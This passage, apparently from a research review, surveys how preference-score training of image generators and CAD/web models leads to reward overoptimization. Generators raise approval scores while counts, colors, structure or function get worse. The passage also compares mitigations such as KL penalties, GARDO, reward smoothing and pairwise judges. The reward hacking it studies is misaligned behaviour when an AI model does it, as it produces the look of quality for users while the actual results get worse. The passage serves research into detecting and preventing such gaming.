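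Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism in both models but lowered aesthetic quality. In the smaller model, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color. Evidently only some of the appeal added by HPS training was incompatible with realism, because the larger model trained with both rewards still beat the original on realism and aesthetic quality, though its consistency was slightly lower.

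All these ratings come from automatic judges, and ArtifactReward is also a vision-language model. It may miss some of the same flaws as GPT-4o, in which case training on one would raise the scores the other gives without fixing those flaws. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators.

### Checking a gain with a second score

Several of these comparisons use a held-out reward, a score not used in training, to check whether a gain is real. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the generator has probably learned something that raises only the training score.

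Black and colleagues ran an early version of this test, in which they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the aesthetic score. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park," the score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. They described the problem as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

A gain on one preference score can also partly carry over to another. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore, its HPS score rose from 0.270 to 0.287. Training directly on HPS raised it to 0.354, so training on PickScore produced about a fifth of that gain. Some of the carry-over may reflect shared errors, because both scores come from adapted versions of the same CLIP network. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of image quality than agreement between unrelated scores would be.

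The choice of held-out score can change the conclusion. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with four methods and compared the results when the aesthetic score reached 7. The average ImageReward score was 0.97 with DDPO but −0.47 with TDPO, a later method whose images were also much less varied. The PickScores for the two methods were nearly the same, at 21.4 and 21.3, so a researcher who held out only PickScore would have missed most of the difference.

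In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) optimized images for an aesthetic score without training the generator, a one-step version of FLUX. Over 500 rounds, they adjusted only the random noise from which it made each image, in whatever direction raised the score. As the aesthetic score rose, ImageReward and HPS, which were not being optimized, fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts.

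The result shows that a generator with no approval training can produce high-scoring but worse images. Ordinary use would seldom produce them, because the adjusted noise no longer resembled random noise. When Hwang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the noise statistically similar to random noise, the aesthetic score still rose without the decline. This matches the theoretical expectation that scores become less reliable as outputs move away from those a generator normally makes. The result does not show how often training a generator's parameters would lead to the same images.

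The choice of reward also mattered. When training used PickScore instead of the aesthetic score, with a different set of prompts, the held-out scores leveled off early instead of falling steadily. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so a model can't as easily raise its score with worse images that ignore the prompt.

### Lower scores for richer images

A held-out score can fall even when the images have not become worse. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that many approval scores penalize detail the prompt did not mention. They had language models add descriptions of style, texture and atmosphere to 800 short prompts, then used six image generators to make pictures from both the short and expanded versions.

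Images from the expanded prompts had lower average scores on CLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore for every generator. The aesthetic score, which is calculated without the prompt, rose for every generator. The table shows the averages for the oldest generator and a recent one.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5, short prompts | Expanded prompts | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, short prompts | Expanded prompts |
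|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 | 0.309 | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 | −0.078 | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 20.69 | 20.40 | 22.03 | 22.01 |
| Aesthetic | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.56 | 6.78 |

Ba and colleagues explain the pattern with an approximation of how CLIP compares an image v with a text t:

CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

I(v;t) is the information that the image and text share, I(t) is the total information in the text, and I(v) is the total information in the image. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain image shows exactly those 4. The score is 4/√(4 · 4), or 1. If a richer image shows the same 4 units and 5 more, the score falls to 4/√(4 · 9), or about 0.67, even though the image still shows everything the prompt asked for. The preference models inherit this tendency to score images lower for extra detail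 because they start from CLIP or a similar network.

The effect is real but often slight, as the columns for the newer generator show, and it depends on which images are compared. In another test, Ba and colleagues used a recent generator and expanded prompts to make richer images, then compared them with images that people had preferred in the Pick-a-Pic collection. ImageReward scored the richer image higher in 58% of pairs, HPS in 72% and PickScore in 75%. The researchers assumed the richer image was better and did not ask people to compare the two. Their main automated evidence for this is the aesthetic score, which was higher for the distorted image in 58% of Hong and colleagues' pairs.

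Ba and colleagues warn that training on such scores could push advanced generators toward sparse images. Their experiments only partly support this. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on plain CLIP scores ruined the model, but tuning it on PickScore increased detail and distorted style and color. The PickScore result fits Clark and colleagues' finding of too much detail better than the predicted sparseness.

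Training on PickScore lowered accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark scored by an object detector rather than another approval score, from 69% to 66%. The share of objects with the right color fell from 80% to 74%, and the share of images that gave each of two objects its own requested color fell from 55% to 48%. Meanwhile, the aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.92 on a separate set of prompts. Training on two other approval scores did not lower overall GenEval accuracy, which was unchanged with HPS and rose by one percentage point with ImageReward.

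### What people thought of the trained generators

Human ratings are more favorable than one might expect from the held-out scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion on HPS. They then showed online workers pairs of images, one from the tuned model and one from the original, and collected 500 responses about quality and 500 about consistency with the text. The workers chose the tuned model's image 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% for consistency.

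Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare generators on 300 prompts for both visual appeal and how well each image expressed the prompt. A generator trained on one of the team's new scores, which rates the image alone and favors richer pictures, won 70.9% of comparisons with the original and 61.7% with the generator trained on PickScore. The tuned FLUX.2-dev's gain on Arena's leaderboard is similar evidence from a much more recent generator.

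These results suggest that approval training does not usually make people like the pictures less. They do not rule out more distortion, because nobody asked the raters to look for it. A rater may choose a striking picture with an extra finger over a dull one because they didn't notice the finger or didn't mind it. The training scores are also meant to predict human preference, so winning these comparisons shows that the training worked as intended. To find out whether objects became less well formed, researchers would have to ask people to mark structural faults in images from the same generator before and after training.

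One set of annotation rules for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL put structure ahead of appeal. A score built from judgments like these is more likely to reflect a defect such as a bent racket than a score built from overall preference, at least when the defect is visible.

### Does a distorted racket count as a failure of function?

A picture of a tennis racket only has to show a racket. If the frame is twisted, the picture fails as a depiction, and a viewer can see the fault. Hong and colleagues measured visual quality in this sense, so their results are not direct evidence of whether generated designs work.

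The distinction is less clear when someone uses a picture as a plan. A furniture maker working from a generated image of a chair needs the legs to meet the seat, and a distortion there becomes a fault in the design. Even then, the image leaves out much of what determines whether the chair works, such as the thickness of hidden joints, the material's strength and the exact dimensions.

The racket is still relevant to design because it is an easy case. Its broken frame is visible in the image, so a score could in principle detect it, but HPS did little better than chance on defects of this kind. A score that misses such a defect is unlikely to detect that a coffee table stands 100 mm too close to a sofa. This is an inference from one kind of fault to another, and a preference model trained on pictures of rooms might judge furniture better than HPS judges rackets.

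A clean image can also mislead by showing an object that wouldn't work. The example of ArtifactReward's tuned question covers lighting, placement, blending and realism. A carefully rendered chair with legs too thin to hold a person could meet all four criteria.

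## Can preference training be made harder to exploit?

Researchers have tried to make approval training safer with methods that don't test whether the output works. These methods limit how far a generator moves from its original behavior, smooth or recalibrate the score, or reward variety. Several have reduced visible damage such as oversaturated color and near-identical images. It is less clear whether they protect qualities that preference models overlook, because most of the papers judge success with other preference models.

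### Why a plain KL penalty slows learning

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but it can slow learning. When He and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval's object checks, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% without a penalty, but only to 81% with a weak one (β = 0.01). The penalty did protect image quality. The HPSv3 score, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73 without the penalty and rose to 10.17 with it. Some of that protection may have come from the penalized generator learning less of the task.

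The penalty slows learning because it applies to every change, good or bad. As the tuned generator improves, it moves further from the original, so the penalty grows and counteracts more of the reward's effect. The penalty also tends to keep good images rare if the original seldom made them. In a counting experiment, the original generator drew ten objects correctly about 1% of the time. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, accuracy on ten reached 28% without a penalty but only 9% with β = 0.04.

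### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious scores

GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to images whose scores look unreliable. For each image, the program calculates

uncertainty = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on two other scores

An image's win rate is the share of other images in the batch that it beats. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on the aesthetic predictor and 20% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.90 minus the average of the other two win rates, 0.25, which is 0.65. The KL penalty applies to roughly the most uncertain 10% of images, and the program adjusts that share during training.

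GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps if it hasn't. This stops the penalty from holding back a generator that has already improved, but removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move from the original model. If each round of training reached its KL optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 would produce the same generator as one round at β = 0.1. In the earlier worked example, 94% of designs would be unworkable after ten rounds, compared with 15% after the first.

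To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, as measured by DINOv3, a network that represents image content. If two images each have an advantage of 1.2, a near-duplicate at a distance of 0.05 ends up with 0.06, while a more distinctive image at 0.4 ends up with 0.48. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the generator isn't rewarded for making bad images that are unusual.

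| Training on GenEval, 2,000 steps | GenEval accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 63% | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 95% | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 81% | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 95% | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalized version and avoided most of the damage, although PickScore and HPSv3 ended slightly below their original levels. It did even better with DiffusionNFT, the training method that Ban and colleagues used, reaching 95% accuracy in 400 steps with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. An ordinary penalty needed 1,200 steps to reach 90% and scored 10.04. Diversity still fell by about a third in that experiment, to 14.6, despite the variety term.

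The main experiments rewarded object checks or readable text instead of approval. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained on approval, using HPS with the generator FLUX.1-dev. They report better held-out scores than with ordinary KL-penalized training, but only in charts. Some of their tests are also not fully independent of the method. It uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward to help choose which images to penalize, yet both also serve as "unseen" measures of success. DINOv3 is used both to reward diversity and to measure it. PickScore and HPSv3 are not used in the method, so their scores are better evidence.

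The extra scores add little computing time, but the method works only when they disagree with the training reward. If all three scores are high for a warmly lit room with a blocked door, the uncertainty is low and the method does not penalize the room.

### Smoothing the reward

Direct-gradient methods such as ReFL and AlignProp are also weak because they follow the preference model's directions for changing an image, and some of those directions raise the score without improving what a person sees. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it.

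Their remedy, RSA-FT, replaces an image's score with approximately the lowest score among very similar images:

smoothed score(x) ≈ r( x − ρ · g/‖g‖ )

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and ρ is the size of a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose image A scores 7.0 but drops to 5.5 after the step, while image B scores 6.8 and drops only to 6.6. Ordinary training favors A, but smoothed training uses the scores after the step and so favors B. RSA-FT also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's parameters before calculating each update. The preference model doesn't need to be retrained.

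Kim and Sim first measured how far scores dropped under such steps while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS. Larger drops went with lower PickScores (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward scores (−0.67). Two measures that change during the same training run can correlate without one causing the other, so their comparisons of training with and without smoothing are more informative. The table gives results on the HPS test prompts. DRTune, another direct-gradient method, saves computation by calculating gradients at only a tenth of the denoising steps.

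| Generator and training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

RSA-FT raised both the training score and the held-out scores, so it did not succeed merely by training less. The gains were much smaller on the newer generator, where PickScore only returned to its original level. Smoothing did not reliably keep images close to the original generator's. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of images fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

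Each update requires extra gradient calculations, but Kim and Sim do not report the added time. Their human study had 17 participants, which they consider too few for firm conclusions. They did not test counting or structure.

Smoothing can remove a high score that depends on a faint pattern of pixels. It probably won't help when a sofa blocks a door, because tiny changes to the picture leave the sofa in place. If people like the room, its score should be as stable as that of a room with a clear door.

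### Comparing images in pairs

Group-relative training can exaggerate trivial differences because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.302 and 0.303 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage." When they trained FLUX.1-dev on the preference model HPS, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. Another preference model, UnifiedReward, gradually pushed the generator toward unnaturally dark images.

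Pref-GRPO asks a vision-language model to compare every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than ordinary scores. But the training formula divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. A more likely benefit is that ranking limits the influence of extreme scores. With ordinary scores, one image far above seven tied images gets an advantage of 2.6, while the winner of a strict ranking of eight gets 1.5.

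The researchers separated the effect of ranking from that of the new pairwise judge by converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. This reduced the drift toward dark images but raised accuracy on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, only from 63.6% to 64.3%. Using the pairwise judge raised it to 69.5%. Ranking may make training more stable, but the pairwise judge accounts for most of the measured gain.

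Comparing every pair takes longer. Scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with sixteen. He and colleagues also tried a faster fix, which was not dividing by the standard deviation. In their GenEval experiment without a KL penalty, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, far below the original 9.70.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the pairwise judgments at random, which lowered UniGenBench accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a judge's consistent preference for striking rooms, whether or not their doors open, does not.

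### Calibrated scores and step-by-step rewards

Some of these ideas have precedents from 2024. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced TextNorm, which checks whether a preference model can tell the requested picture from similar alternatives. For "two dogs," the alternatives might include "three dogs" and "three cats." The calibrated reward is

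exp(r(prompt)/τ) / [ exp(r(prompt)/τ) + Σ exp(r(alternative)/τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the formula separates the scores. If the image scores equally well for "two dogs" and "three dogs," and much lower for the rest, its reward is about 0.5. The method averages the calibrated rewards from ImageReward and PickScore, and in some cases subtracts a penalty when they disagree. GARDO later used disagreement in a similar way, to decide where to apply its KL penalty.

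Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 27,500 images, each labeled by three people as matching or not matching its prompt. On prompts that specified a number of objects, ImageReward ranked a matching image above a non-matching one 66% of the time, PickScore 73% and TextNorm 81%. Human raters then compared generators trained with these scores. With supervised training on high-scoring images, the TextNorm generator won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as it lost, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, prompt match improved even more, but image quality fell. The researchers suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mostly concerned prompt match. The method also has to score each image against every alternative prompt.

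The same year, in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues traced overoptimization to the training process. They argued that scoring only the final image leaves out the steps that formed it, and that the network that estimates rewards remains too influenced by what it learned early in training, a tendency called primacy bias. Their method, TDPO, estimates a reward at each step, and one version periodically resets the reward network's most active units.

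TDPO has done poorly in later comparisons. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0. ImageReward was then 0.68 with TDPO, 0.90 with DDPO and 1.00 with their own method, SGPO, compared with 0.92 for the original generator. SGPO rewards early denoising steps for moving away from the starting noise and late steps for staying close to the original generator's output. It uses approval only in the middle steps, when the picture has taken shape but can still change. Training to a given PickScore took 6.6 hours instead of 10.4. Quality still declined somewhat when the researchers pushed the aesthetic score higher.

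### Rewarding a whole batch

A score for one image cannot show that a generator keeps making the same picture. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the two rival methods with the highest scores on a preference benchmark also produced the least diverse images.

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward sets of images rather than individual images. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and variation of features in generated and real images; lower values are better. Calculating the FID normally takes about 50,000 images, so they keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 with new ones and measure the FID of the updated set. All 50 new images receive the same reward, based on that measurement.

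The researchers tested this on SiT, a generator that makes pictures from category labels. Their method improved its FID from 8.30 to 5.77, while training on ImageReward worsened it to 34.26 and produced repetitive images with strange rainbow patterns. The comparison favors their method because they trained directly on FID, but a distance based on a different network also improved, from 230 to 165. The best run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. The gains nearly vanished when the generator used the faster sampling procedure, which adds no randomness.

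This method trains the generator for resemblance to real images instead of approval. That could help with rooms if most real rooms have unobstructed doors and the image features used for the comparison change when a door is blocked. FID's features come from a network trained to classify objects, so they may not reflect that a gap is 100 mm too narrow.

Other methods keep the approval score and encourage variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that a simple diversity bonus can change which generator is optimal, and proves that its own bonus does not. That bonus therefore can't help when the approval score makes the wrong generator optimal. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) requires no training. Its method works while a finished generator makes a batch, requiring every image to reach a minimum score and the batch to be varied. Using a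 minimum reduces the pressure toward extreme scores, but an image of an attractive room with a blocked door can still reach it.

### Judging one preference model by another

A higher held-out preference score is weak evidence about faults that both it and the training score miss. Wang and colleagues showed how misleading a higher held-out score can be by testing the same generators with preference models and with more direct checks of content.

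| FLUX.1-dev | Original | Trained on HPS | Trained with Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.52 |
| Correct number of objects | 71.6% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Two objects, each in its requested color | 42.3% | 34.8% | 57.3% |
| 3D spatial relations, out of 100 | 40.0 | 33.8 | 44.0 |

After training on HPS, all three held-out preference scores rose, while counting, color and 3D placement got worse. A developer who relied on PickScore and ImageReward would have concluded that the gain was real. Training on UnifiedReward, with the same prompts and procedure, slightly improved counting, to 72.3%, so the loss depended on the choice of reward. This is unusually direct evidence that approval training can damage something other than looks, although it comes from one generator and concerns the content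 of pictures.

In GARDO's experiments, training on object checks without a penalty produced the opposite trade-off, lowering scores on PickScore and HPSv3, which predict human preference.

| Work | People rated the trained generator | Structure or counting |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No | Counts, positions, colors and text |
| Kim and Sim | Yes, 17 people | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Counts, positions and colors |
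| Kim and colleagues | Yes, three people per image set | Human labels for counts and object combinations |
| Yan, Peng and colleagues | Yes, against four other generators | Only in example images |
| Li and colleagues | Not in the main experiments | No |

Wang and colleagues used human judgments to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automatic judge for UniGenBench. Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 questions about whether an image met a requirement. This agreement supports the benchmark but does not show which generator people prefer.

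Of the checks in these papers, those on object counts and positions come closest to testing function, but they don't test whether the objects would work. A picture of four chairs passes the check for "four chairs" even if none of them could hold a person.

### What these methods can promise about function

These remedies help most when a preference model makes a mistake that another score can expose. In the earlier example, a few overrated designs came to dominate under strong optimization. If a remedy lowered their scores to match the other unworkable designs, the same training would reduce the unworkable share from 10% to less than 0.1%.

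Smoothing, ranking and averaging several preference models would all preserve people's real preference for a less functional design. A strong KL penalty would limit both the harm and the improvement in looks that the developer wanted.

Making training more stable does not improve function if the score does not measure it. A better judge can help with faults it can detect, as the gains in counting and placement under Pref-GRPO suggest. Those faults might include an obviously blocked door. None of these experiments measured a walkway or put a load on a chair, so they do not show that a generated design will work.

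## How often do good-looking generated designs fail to work?

The failure rate for generated designs depends on what researchers test. When general-purpose language models design machine parts, reported failure rates range from 0% to 88%, depending partly on the required format. Generated web pages nearly always load, but in one recent comparison every model scored below 50% on whether the pages' functions worked.

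Most of these rates come from models that researchers used as released, without training them on approval of their designs. Only a few studies measured function before and after training.

### Product concepts drawn as pictures

Engineers can't build or simulate a product directly from a picture. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed, 2021) lists physical feasibility among four basic challenges for the field. It notes that someone may have to convert an image into a 3D model before simulating how the design performs. It is simpler to ask people whether the pictured product looks feasible.

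In *CAD-Prompted Generative Models*, Chong, Rayan and colleagues (2024) studied the feasibility of generated bicycle designs. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, without adding any approval training, to make 420 pictures from 15 text prompts. Thirty people, who needed no design experience, used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that a bicycle was feasible. Each picture received ten ratings.

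In some settings, the generator also received a CAD image of an ordinary bicycle as a guide. Even the weakest guidance made the results look significantly more feasible. Stronger guidance generally made them look more feasible still, up to a point, but also made the designs less novel. Perceived feasibility and novelty had a correlation of −0.73.

That correlation suggests that if people prefer novel bicycles, they will tend to choose ones that look less feasible, so training for their approval could work against function. But the researchers didn't ask which bicycles people liked, and some of the infeasibility came from the prompts, which included a bicycle with propellers for wheels and one that could "fly and dive."

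The study gives no failure rate because nobody checked whether a bicycle would carry a rider. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also several generations old, so its crude errors, such as triangular wheels, are poor evidence about current generators. A newer generator that draws round wheels and complete frames would probably get higher ratings, but those ratings would still measure only whether the bicycle looks rideable.

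### Machine parts

Machine parts are easier to test when a language model describes them in a format that software can build from. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) gave seven general-purpose language models 97 specifications for plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. Each model filled in a structured form with dimensions and hole positions. A program then tried to turn each form into a mesh, a 3D surface made of triangles.

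The researchers did not train the models. Each model could revise a part up to three times, using software checks and a vision-language model's comments on pictures of the part. The system kept the version with the best overall score.

| Model | Parts that produced a mesh | Visual critic's average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 0.522 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 0.517 |
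| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 0.625 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55% | 0.564 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 49% | 0.575 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 29% | 0.607 |

INTELLECT-3 failed on 71% of the parts and ranked last overall, but it had the second-highest score from the visual critic. That score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds of the critic's feedback, more than any other model's. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that the model makes parts that look right in a picture but are geometrically broken.

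A simpler explanation is that the critic didn't score parts without a mesh, because it needs pictures and the program can't draw those parts. If failed parts had counted as zero, INTELLECT-3's average could not have exceeded 0.29. The reported 0.607 therefore probably describes mainly the parts that produced a mesh, and the rise to 0.82 may partly reflect a change in which parts the critic saw. A developer who watched only the critic's score would be misled either way, but the result is only weak evidence that the critic approved of broken parts. It provides no evidence about approval training, because the model's parameters never changed.

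The researchers also ran the same procedure with software checks but no visual critic. For six of the seven models, adding the critic changed the share of parts that produced a mesh by about two percentage points or less. For GLM-4.5, the share fell from 69% without the critic to 55% with it, but a large drop in one model doesn't establish a general effect.

Producing a mesh is also an easy test to pass, since even a plate with its bolt holes in the wrong places passes it. On a separate check of whether the holes, dimensions and edge treatments matched the specification, the four most reliable models scored about 0.88 out of 1.

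Models fail much more often when they must write the part as a sequence of drawing commands. In *RA-CAD*, Yan, He and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models eight example sequences and then asked for new ones. On one set of test descriptions, 54% of GPT-4o's sequences failed to build a shape, as did 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 88% of GLM-5.2's. These newer DeepSeek and GLM models did far worse than the older ones in the table above. The requested parts differed, but the format probably matters too, because a form with a few fixed shapes leaves fewer ways to write something impossible.

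### Web pages that load but don't respond

Browsers tolerate many coding errors, so a web page can look finished even if its buttons do nothing. *Beyond NL2Code*, a 2026 survey of models that write code from text and images, warns that benchmarks based on a page's static appearance bias the field toward "appearance-level correctness". Newer benchmarks also test whether the page works when used.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, compared 19 models released between August 2025 and July 2026. One of the benchmarks they used, WebGen-Bench, has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases. An AI agent carries out each test on the generated site and gives full, half or no credit. The table shows the average credit for tests of design and tests of function.

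| Model | Sites that failed to start | Design tests | Functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 80.3 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 75.8 | 41.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 73.4 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 73.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.0% | 70.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4% | 61.5 | 26.0 |

All 19 models scored higher on design than on function, and none earned even half of the functional credit. But the functional tests may just be harder. The averages also don't show whether the most attractive sites were the ones that failed.

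The second benchmark, *Cookie-Bench* (2026), scores each model for looks and for function on the same set of small browser games. Its scoring rules suggest deducting one point for a main button or form that does nothing, and at least two if it is essential. Qwen3.7-Flash scored 84.0 for looks and 54.2 for function, while the older Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.9 and 65.0. Across the 19 models, the score for looks is a poor guide to how well a model's games work. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.4, and it falls to about 0.2 without GPT-OSS-120B, which scored far below the others on looks.

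Generated designs don't always fail more often in function than in looks. *VideoVIBE* (2026) examined pages from seven generators and found the most failures in the quality of motion and in visual hierarchy, meaning how clearly a page shows what matters most. Broken features and faulty transitions between states were also common, but less so.

A combined score can hide the difference between looks and function. Vision2Web, one of the benchmarks that *InterWebCoder* (2026) uses, averages a visual score and a functional score. A page that scores 90 for looks and 30 for function therefore gets the same 60 as a page that scores 60 for both. *WebWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both the total score and the share of browser tests passed.

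None of these comparisons separates models trained on approval of web pages from models without such training.

### CAD models before and after visual training

Few studies have directly tested whether training for human approval makes designs fail more often. For machine parts, the closest comparisons use language models trained to write CAD commands. These comparisons measure only whether software can build the shape, and their visual judges rated realism or match to the description more than attractiveness.

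In *Text-to-CAD Generation Through Infusing Visual Feedback in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained a system called CADFusion both to reproduce correct command sequences and to improve on visual feedback. For the visual feedback, the model wrote several sequences for each description, and a vision-language model scored pictures of the resulting parts on how regular and realistic the shapes looked, whether there were the right number of them, and whether their arrangement looked natural. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favor the higher-scoring part in each pair.

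The table compares versions of the system. A sequence is invalid if software can't build a shape from it. The visual score comes from GPT-4o, which was not the judge used in training.

| Training | Invalid sequences | Visual score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sequences only | 4.84% | 7.69 |
| Then visual preferences only | 88.87% | 5.94 |
| Then one round alternating visual preferences and correct sequences | 4.42% | 8.76 |
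| Three alternating rounds | 4.21% | 8.89 |
| Five alternating rounds | 6.20% | 8.96 |
| One alternating round, with people scoring the parts | 17.03% | 8.28 |

Training on visual preferences alone ruined the model. Its visual score fell too, so it didn't trade function for looks. The likely reason is that the team removed invalid parts before forming the preference pairs, so the model couldn't learn from them that a valid part is better than an invalid one. Training that ignores validity doesn't necessarily reduce it, but here the model lost much of its ability to write well-formed commands, probably as a side effect of other changes to its parameters.

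Alternating the two kinds of training prevented the damage and still raised the visual score. But between the third and fifth rounds, the visual score rose by only 0.07 while invalid sequences increased from 4.2% to 6.2%, or about 20 more failures in a test set of roughly 1,000 parts. This increase could be an early sign of a trade-off, but it is close to what chance could produce.

The version trained on people's scores comes closest to training on human approval. After one round, 17% of its sequences were invalid, compared with 4.4% when a vision-language model did the scoring. The researchers suggest that people scored the parts inconsistently. This result alone can't separate the effect of inconsistent scoring from that of people's preferences.

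People also ranked parts from the final CADFusion system above those of GPT-4o and Text2CAD, an earlier system trained without visual feedback. But CADFusion failed nearly twice as often as Text2CAD, with an invalidity rate of 6.20% compared with 3.37%.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Yan, He and colleagues retested CADFusion and Text2CAD on their own cleaned version of the data, 22% and 66% of the sequences, respectively, were invalid. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more informative about the effects of training.

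### Replacing the visual judge with a compiler

In *CAD-Judge*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that visual judges are slow, expensive and open to reward hacking. They instead used a CAD compiler, the program that turns commands into a solid shape. They counted a command sequence as good if it compiled and the shape closely matched a reference part. They measured the match by Chamfer distance, the average squared distance from points on each shape to the nearest point on the other.

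This training made shapes more accurate but did not reduce the share of invalid sequences. The median distance from the reference fell by a quarter, while the invalid share went from 3.07% to 3.23%, or about 11 more failures in a test set of about 6,900. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Using the compiler after training helped more. When a sequence failed, the system gave the model the error message and let it try once more. This reduced invalid sequences to 2.52% without the compiler-based training and 1.54% with it.

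Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a visual judge. It ranked pictures of parts by how well they matched the written description, and the researchers trained a model on preference pairs built from those rankings. That model produced 6.02% invalid sequences, compared with 2.76% for a model trained on pairs ranked by distance from the reference. Its shapes were also less accurate, with a median distance from the reference about eight times as large.

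Both models learned from pairs, so this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of judge affects validity. Training on the visual judge's rankings may also have made the model worse than it was before preference training. The untuned model produced 2.52% invalid sequences with one retry, but the paper doesn't state whether the model trained on visual rankings also had a retry.

Geometric rewards could also teach models to take shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues' model did worse than a rival system on arcs in other collections of parts. They suspect it learned to avoid arcs, which are harder to get right than lines and circles. Their before-and-after test doesn't support this, since accuracy on arcs rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.47.

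A reward for validity can have a much larger effect when the model starts out producing many invalid designs. Yan, He and colleagues rewarded their model for accurate commands and an accurate finished shape, but gave no reward for the shape if the commands failed to run. Before this training, 90% of the model's sequences were invalid. Afterward, 11% were invalid when the model had a single attempt, and 1% when it could also critique and revise its work. Zhou and colleagues' model had much less room to improve because its invalid rate started at about 3%.

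### A game generator that worked better and looked worse

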